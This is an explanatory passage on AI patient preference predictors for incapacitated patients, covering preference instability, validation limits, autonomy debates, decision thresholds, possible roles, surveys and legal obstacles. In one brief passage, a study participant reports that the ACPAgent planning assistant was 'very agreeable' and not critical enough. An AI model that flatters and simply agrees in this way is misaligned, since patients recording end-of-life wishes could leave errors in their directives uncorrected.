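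Patients can give some guidance on this conflict in advance. The form Mrs. Cornel signed included a sentence accepting that a doctor might act on her request even if she had since changed her mind. The sentence was preprinted, so her signature may not reflect much thought. An interviewer could instead describe someone like Margo and ask the patient whether her present wishes or her future contentment should decide. Dresser's supporters would not consider the answer binding, but relatives would know what the patient thought.

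### How much treatment preferences change

What a person said last year may be a poor guide to what they would say today, because preferences can change. The systematic review *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* covers 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

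That figure probably overstates how often people really change their minds, because the review counts a single different answer as instability. Suppose a patient's view never changes, but she gives an unusual answer one time in ten, because she is tired or misreads the question:

| Times she is asked | Chance that at least one answer differs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |

The studies questioned patients between two and seven times. Among the 15 studies that the reviewers rated as good, each additional round of questions was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients whose answers changed, much as in this example. The length of follow-up made no detectable difference, although real changes of mind should accumulate with time. Both results are imprecise because there were only 15 studies.

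Some of the change is systematic, however. Individual studies in the review linked changes to hopelessness, depression, a recent hospital stay and a poor understanding of the prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive treatment. That kind of change moves a patient's answer away from what she would choose if well informed, so a newer answer isn't automatically a better one.

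A much larger Dutch study found almost no change. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, the researchers asked them whether anything important had happened, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their end-of-life preferences. In every round, about 97% to 98% of those who had experienced such an event said their preferences were the same or stronger.

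The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of comparing their answers over time. The experiments with swapped answers suggest that people can overlook differences between what they said and what they later defend. The Dutch participants also belonged to a right-to-die association or a Christian patients' organization, and had cared enough to complete a directive, which only 7% of Dutch people had done. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research in which people were more likely to change their minds about treatments they had not covered in a directive, and these are the people for whom a hospital would most need a prediction.

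Some priorities also change more than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed 82 frail older people for up to 24 weeks. Their ratings of the importance of extending life were stable in only 61% of cases, while at least 80% gave stable ratings for each of five other goals, including comfort, independence and staying out of the hospital. The least stable priority is also one of the most important, because almost every prediction about life support depends on how much the patient wants a longer life.

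### Adapting to illness and disability

A stable preference can also rest on a poor forecast. Dresser cites research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own future feelings. People often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and many who become disabled adjust and have a better quality of life than people without disabilities expect. Dresser gives no figures for the size of the error, and an average error would not show whether a particular patient is wrong. Mrs. Cornel, for example, correctly predicted that she would be miserable in a nursing home.

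Even a moderate error could reverse a prediction. Suppose that while the invented patient is healthy, she gives a weight of 0.5 to each point of dependence and 0.2 to each extra month of life. A treatment that adds 12 months and 5 points of dependence then has a utility of −0.1, and she has a 48% chance of accepting it. If a few months of living with help lowered her weight for dependence to 0.2, the utility would be 1.4 and the chance 80%. The 48% could be an accurate prediction of what she would say before the illness, and the 80% could be an accurate prediction of what she would say after adapting to it.

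*Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes a proposed system, the *digital life model*, that would try to predict the second figure. It would start with a person's current values and simulate how they might change, using evidence about how similar people expected to respond to an illness and how they actually responded. This would correct a known bias, but it would also bring back the objection to patient preference predictors, since other people's adaptation would count against the patient's stated view. Adaptation also doesn't prove that the earlier view was wrong, because a person may dread becoming content with very little even if she knows she probably would.

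### Why nobody can check the answer

Ideally, a developer would compare each prediction with what the incapacitated patient wanted. Earp and colleagues explain why this is hard, if not impossible. The patient can't say what she wants, and there may be no record of what she thought about the decision. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her, so she may not give the answer she would have given before.

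The proposed substitutes each test something narrower:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People with capacity answer hypothetical cases | Whether a system predicts stated choices better than relatives do | Whether those choices would survive the illness |
| Patients close to losing capacity make a choice | Whether older records predict a late, more realistic answer | What they would want afterwards |
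| Recovered patients judge the decision | Whether they accept it now | What those who died or never recovered would have thought |
| Researchers observe how similar patients adapt | How far people's forecasts usually miss | Whether this patient would adapt |

Asking recovered patients can mislead badly, though it is the most tempting of these. Suppose doctors treat 100 people, 30 recover well enough to answer, and 27 of those are glad. The 90% approval rate comes entirely from patients for whom treatment worked. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* discusses Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and at 18 was glad she had changed her mind. Her later view deserves weight, but if she had kept refusing and died, she could not have told anyone whether she still agreed with her decision.

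Tests with hypothetical cases have a different flaw, because they score a system against people's forecasts of their own reactions. If people wrongly forecast that they won't adapt, a system that has learned to repeat their forecasts will score better than one that correctly predicts they will. Training or testing a system on such forecasts therefore risks circularity, according to the article on children.

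Broström argues that studies of how well relatives predict patients' answers can't show that relatives are bad at substituted judgment, because the studies measured what patients said under survey conditions. Substituted judgment concerns what patients would choose under better conditions, and relatives might be better at judging that. By the same reasoning, P4-DT's high match rate doesn't show that it is good at substituted judgment.

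Earp and colleagues respond that every method has this problem, including asking relatives or doctors, so it makes sense to compare methods on the best tests available. This is a fair defense of testing, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of how accurately a method predicts what patients would want. Researchers could also narrow the gap by recording a patient's first answer, giving her the survival rates and a few days to think, then recording a second answer and checking which one the system predicts better. This would test predictions of informed choices for people who can still speak, but not predictions of what they would want after a severe stroke.

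### A correct prediction is not a choice

Even a perfect predictor would face the objection that the patient never made the decision. Broström argues that the usual reasons for respecting people's choices don't apply to choices they only would have made. Choosing develops a person's capacity to run her own life, may be valuable in itself, and makes her accountable for the result. An unconscious patient gains none of this when someone else correctly predicts her choice. Dworkin makes a similar point about other people building the life they consider most consistent with someone's character.

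Marchegiani gives an extreme example of the earlier complaint that a prediction can be right for reasons the patient would not have given. In her example, a language model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. The model might correctly predict that a patient with those habits would refuse, but the prediction would not be based on anything the patient valued.

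Phillips and Wendler's reply distinguishes two senses of autonomy. One is freedom from interference with one's decisions, which they agree an unconscious patient who left no instructions cannot have. The other is having one's life follow one's own plans and values, which other people can still help with. If a woman cared above all about her independence, a treatment decision based on that value gives her a kind of indirect control. Making decisions this way also reassures people who are still healthy that their values will count if they lose capacity. The reply supports predictions based on a patient's values, but not predictions based on her taste in films.

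Broström suggests that substituted judgment matters mainly as an expression of respect. A husband who asks what his wife would have wanted takes her point of view seriously, and on this account he doesn't wrong her if he sincerely tries to answer and makes a mistake. It isn't obvious what this implies for using a machine to predict her wishes. He would show her little respect if he accepted a model's prediction and stopped thinking about her, or if he ignored good evidence of her wishes because he preferred his own guess.

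The objection is much weaker if the patient chose to have the system used. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in their advance directives whether they want a relative or a statistical tool to determine their treatment. A patient who did this would be making an actual decision, while she had capacity, about how others should decide for her. Each prediction would still not be her own choice, just as her daughter's decisions would not be her own if she had named her daughter as surrogate.

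## Using an uncertain prediction in a real decision

Even if a patient has agreed to the use of a predictive system, it can give her doctors only a probability, and they still have to decide whether to treat her. Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance that she would want a treatment. Whether that is high enough to treat her depends on how bad it would be to give her a treatment she doesn't want, compared with withholding one she does.

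### From a probability to a decision

Let $p$ be the probability that she would want the treatment, $c_1$ the cost of wrongly withholding it, and $c_2$ the cost of wrongly giving it. Withholding has an expected cost of $p\,c_1$, and treating has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_2$. Treating is therefore the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as wrongly treating, the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.2, and doctors should treat her even if the predicted chance that she would want treatment is only 40%. If wrongly treating is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and they should not treat her even at 75%.

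A match rate ignores this, because it counts both mistakes equally. In an earlier example, 65 of 100 patients wanted CPR, and a questionnaire divided them into two groups of 50, in which 90% and 40% wanted it. Doctors could attempt CPR on everyone or only on the first group:

| Policy | Match rate | Wrongly denied CPR | Wrongly given CPR | Total cost if denial is four times as bad | Total cost if unwanted CPR is four times as bad |
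|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65% | 0 | 35 | 35 | 140 |
| First group only | 75% | 20 | 5 | 85 | 40 |

If denial is the worse mistake, the policy with the higher match rate does more than twice as much harm. At a threshold of 0.2, the questionnaire shouldn't change any decision, since both groups' probabilities are above it. But if an overconfident system reported 5% for the second group instead of 40%, following it would deny CPR to 20 people who wanted it. Calibration matters most when errors in the stated probability can move it across the threshold.

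### Whose costs count

How much worse one error is than the other depends on the patient's values. One person may dread being kept alive against her wishes, while another may fear that doctors will give up too early. In the opinion article *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, the surgeon Weinstein (2026) argues that AI can calculate probabilities but can't determine what they mean to a particular person. But a system can at least include a question about how much worse the patient considers one error than the other.

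An interviewer could describe 100 people who gave the same answers as the patient but can no longer speak, and explain that doctors must treat all of them or none. The interviewer then asks how many of the 100 would have to want the treatment for treating everyone to be right. An answer of 20 gives a threshold of 0.2. The question is hard, and its wording could influence the answer, so the interviewer should also ask how many would have to not want the treatment for withholding it to be right. The two answers should add up to about 100.

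One ratio won't fit every decision, because the harm of wrongly treating someone probably depends on the state in which they survive. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* reports that survivors who recovered well usually agreed afterwards with the treatment they had received. Agreement was lowest among those left in poor condition, especially after a stroke.

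Unwanted treatment may also be common. In *Goal-Concordant Care After Severe Acute Brain Injury*, the families of 214 patients reported what the patient would prioritize and what care they were getting. Families thought 71 patients would put comfort first, but only 23 patients were receiving care focused on comfort. Some of the others may have been on life support only until their prognosis became clearer, and families are often wrong about such wishes. Still, a rule of treating whenever in doubt harms some patients by giving them treatment they would not want.

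### Roles for the system

The 15 people who trained ACPAgent imagined several roles for it, from helping them think to deciding for them. Each role carries a different risk:

| Role | Main risk | Who can catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a person write a directive | The system's suggestion replaces her own view | The patient |
| Evidence for a surrogate | The surrogate ignores a correct prediction or follows a wrong one | The surrogate and doctors |
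| Advocate in a family dispute | One side's mistaken account gains authority | Relatives on the other side, or a mediator |
| Proxy with human sign-off | The person signing approves without checking | The person signing |
| Proxy without sign-off | A wrong prediction directly determines treatment | Probably nobody in time |

**Helping with a directive** is the role closest to being used in practice. In a pilot described by Northeastern University, 49 of 55 emergency patients completed a conversation with an AI voice assistant about their end-of-life wishes. *PreCare* (2025) presents a system of three AI assistants for advance care planning. Mistakes are easiest to fix in this role because the patient can read the draft, but she may not notice them if the system agrees with everything she says. One man in the study by Sim and colleagues complained that ACPAgent was "very agreeable" and should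 have been more critical. Another, who knew of Taiwan's nurse-led planning, doubted that software could replace a trained professional.

Funer and Hempeler want developers to put as much effort into this role as into prediction, because a directive records a person's own decision. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting directives have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Developers could do both, since one interview could produce a directive for the situations a patient has considered and a value model for the rest.

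**Evidence for a surrogate.** According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler proposed three ways for a surrogate to use a prediction: as a topic for discussion, as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that the surrogate needs a compelling reason to override. A weak default would help surrogates who have no idea what the patient wanted. But many patients leave a preselected answer on a directive unchanged, and surrogates might likewise accept a wrong prediction. In the small test of P4-DT, by contrast, surrogates gained little from a tool that was usually right.

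Surrogates can catch errors in a prediction because they know things missing from the patient's record, though their own values may bias them. A sensible procedure would have the surrogate write down an answer before seeing the prediction and, if the two differ, explain which of the patient's statements or past choices support their answer. Earp and colleagues think such disagreements could reveal when money or grief is influencing a surrogate. They also acknowledge critics' worry that relatives may feel they have to prove the machine wrong.

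Some ACPAgent participants wanted the agent to act as their advocate and defend their wishes against their families. One woman preferred it to relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Another participant suggested that an independent recommender could spare a widow's children a painful decision. Such a system might have settled the disagreement between S's husband and parents about tube feeding.

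Critics cited by Earp and colleagues argue that a system used to settle disputes should clearly outperform surrogates. Its average match rate wouldn't show that it does, because families probably disagree most about the patients who are hardest to predict. Researchers would need to test it on cases in which relatives disagree. Until then, it would be safer for the system to show everyone what the patient said than to decide which relative is right.

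The most ambitious proposal that Funer and Hempeler describe would make an algorithm the proxy, with the authority to decide, when a patient has no legally authorized surrogate. The need is real, since six of the 15 people in the study by Sim and colleagues could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Without the algorithm, a stranger may decide for such patients. But they also have no relative who might notice that a prediction sounds nothing like them.

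Requiring a doctor's signature solves only part of this problem. A doctor can check the diagnosis, the prognosis and whether the patient made the statements the system cites, but one who never met her can't easily judge whether the system interpreted those statements correctly. Whether a doctor signs may also depend on who is on duty. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* modeled how doctors at two Dutch hospitals choose between continuing life support, trying it for a limited time and withdrawing it. Doctors still training in intensive care gave a patient's frailty more weight than fully qualified specialists did.

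One woman who had trained ACPAgent trusted it but wanted another person to see that she had gone through the process. A witness at that stage could notice confusion or pressure from relatives while she could still correct the record. Such a witness may protect a patient without family more than a signature years later.

### What the system should show

A bare "yes" or "no" hides almost everything a family needs. For the invented patient's broken hip, a responsible output might look like this:

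| Item | What the family sees |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 73% chance that she would accept rehabilitation |
| Prediction without the letter below | 50% |
| Main evidence | Her letter to a friend, March 2026: she couldn't bear to have her daughter wash her |
| Answers that don't help | Her choices about treatments in which pain and dependence rose together |
| Never discussed | Rehabilitation, or pain separately from dependence |
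| Her threshold | Treat if at least 40 in 100 people like her would want it |

A participant in the study by Sim and colleagues asked for something like the first row, such as 60% yes and 40% no, because a plain answer felt judgmental. But a percentage can look more exact than it is. The 73% depends on a made-up factor of four for how strongly the letter suggests a fear of dependence rather than pain. A factor of two would give 63%, and a factor of eight would give 80%. A good display would show the family that all three predictions are above her threshold of 40%, so they don't need to know the exact factor.

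The display should date each statement, because preferences change, and name its source. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher in Washington State, built a chatbot of his late father from letters and recordings. In UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life*, Ahmad remembers his father as easygoing but says his much older siblings would describe him as strict. A value model built from one child's memories could likewise represent that child's view of the patient.

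Families should also see how the system performed when the patient tested it. The woman who wanted a witness said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent. The record of these tests should count only first attempts.

### When the system should refuse to predict

Without the letter, two value models fit the invented patient's answers equally well. One gives a 12% chance that she would accept rehabilitation, and the other gives 88%. Her threshold of 40% lies between them, so the decision depends on whether she minds pain or dependence more, which her answers don't settle. The system should state that question instead of reporting an average of 50%. If her threshold were 10%, both predictions would exceed it, and the system could safely recommend rehabilitation.

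The system should refuse some cases even when its confidence is high. The logistic formula gave a near-certain prediction that she would accept ten more years at the worst burden, although this trade-off was far larger than any she had judged. The system should also refuse if the amounts are far outside the range the patient judged, or if the case includes an important factor she never considered, such as being aware but unable to communicate.

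Refusing to predict can improve decisions if someone else does better on the difficult cases. Suppose a system correctly predicts 54 of 60 familiar cases and 21 of 40 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 75. If it leaves the unfamiliar cases to relatives who are right 68% of the time, the total rises to about 81. But if relatives also find those cases hard and are right only 55% of the time, the total is 76, a gain of just one. Researchers should therefore report how often a system refuses and how well people do on the cases it refuses.

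Doctors still have to act when the system gives no prediction. The system should then direct them to whatever evidence exists, for example by retrieving the patient's own words, as Marchegiani proposes. If that evidence doesn't help, they should decide based on the patient's best interests.

### What patients, surrogates and doctors want

Most people seem to like the idea of a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked 1,169 people to imagine losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% wanted a predictor to be part of the decision, and 15.2% did not.

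Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had recently acted as surrogates, making medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a patient preference predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some saw it as a starting point for their own thinking, and one woman thought it might reassure surrogates that they weren't alone. According to the study's summary, the five who refused all did so because they believed surrogates should follow the patient's best interests. The detailed results give that reason for only two of them, and also mention doubts about the data and fear of bias.

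People gave these views about a statistical predictor that nobody had used, assuming it would work. They might feel differently about a language model trained on their emails.

Patients and surrogates disagree about who should be in charge. In the interviews, 24 of the 26 surrogates thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. But Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred the more accurate method of predicting their wishes, even when another method was less stressful for their families. Howard and colleagues suggest that patients and surrogates discuss this in advance. A patient whose surrogate won't accept her preferred method could then name a different surrogate.

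Five surrogates feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. A hospital could do this by raising the threshold, without changing any predictions. In the CPR example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would deny CPR to the whole second group, including the 20 people who wanted it. The threshold should therefore come from the patient and appear in her record, where her family can see it. Howard and colleagues also suggest an independent board to oversee such tools.

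Doctors appear more hesitant. In a German survey that Earp and colleagues cite, anesthesiologists and internists worried that AI predictors couldn't explain their answers and would overlook a patient's individuality. They also saw possible benefits, including saved time and less bias.

### Legal obstacles

A system that only advises a surrogate needs less legal authority than one that decides. US state laws on choosing a surrogate rank the patient's relatives, so replacing them with a program would probably require new legislation. In Singapore, where ACPAgent was tested, Sim and colleagues explain that doctors must consider the patient's best interests and don't have to follow an advance care plan or a legally appointed proxy on resuscitation. Doctors there therefore wouldn't have to follow an AI agent's refusal of CPR, even if the agent represented the patient perfectly.

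Privacy is another obstacle, because medical records and private messages are sensitive. Earp and colleagues want patients to give permission before they lose capacity. If a patient hasn't, a surrogate could consent for them, or the system could use only public material. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would avoid sending data to an outside company, but the hospital would still need permission to use the data.

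It is also unclear who would be liable for a wrong prediction. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies that keep relatives and doctors responsible for the decision. This may seem unfair to a daughter who followed a recommendation she could not check. The law has received less attention than the ethics. Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI predictors and left the legal questions to a later study.

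### Fitting the timing of intensive care

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that hospitals don't use predictors mainly because of poor design, more than ethics or accuracy. Developers have treated predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives that produce a few general preferences for every setting, which the paper calls the "substitutive design fallacy". A general preference such as "no life support if severely disabled" doesn't help much in the first hours after a brain injury, when nobody knows how disabled the patient will be.

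*Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* (2025) advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a brain injury before predicting recovery, partly to avoid withdrawing life support too early. A poor early prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because if doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, the death seems to confirm it. An early prediction that a patient would refuse treatment could add to this problem if it assumes a bad outcome that is still uncertain.

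The harm a mistake would do also changes over time. At first, the threshold for treating should be low, because doctors can usually stop a treatment that turns out to be unwanted, but they can't reverse a death. The threshold should rise once severe disability is nearly certain, because continuing may mean years of life that the patient didn't want. A time-limited trial of treatment suits the period in between, because it gives doctors time to learn more about her prognosis and her family time to look for evidence of her wishes.

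A useful system would make a new prediction at each major decision, using the current prognosis, and show which information is still missing. For example, it might predict that a patient would accept emergency surgery for an even chance of living independently, but would refuse a long-term feeding tube if she no longer had that chance. These predictions are consistent, but a system that stored only "wants treatment" or "refuses treatment" couldn't express both.

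### Where deployment stands

In October 2025, Ferrario and colleagues reported that no hospital had adopted a patient preference predictor in the 18 years since the idea was first proposed. There seem to be no reports of routine use since then. Earp's group was still building its prototype in April 2026, and the published test of P4-DT was small.

Other uses of AI are reaching seriously ill patients sooner than systems that predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. The National Academies' *Webinar Series*, held in October 2026, covered tools that identify people who might benefit from palliative care, talk with patients, or assist doctors during appointments. Its published agenda did not mention systems that make such predictions.
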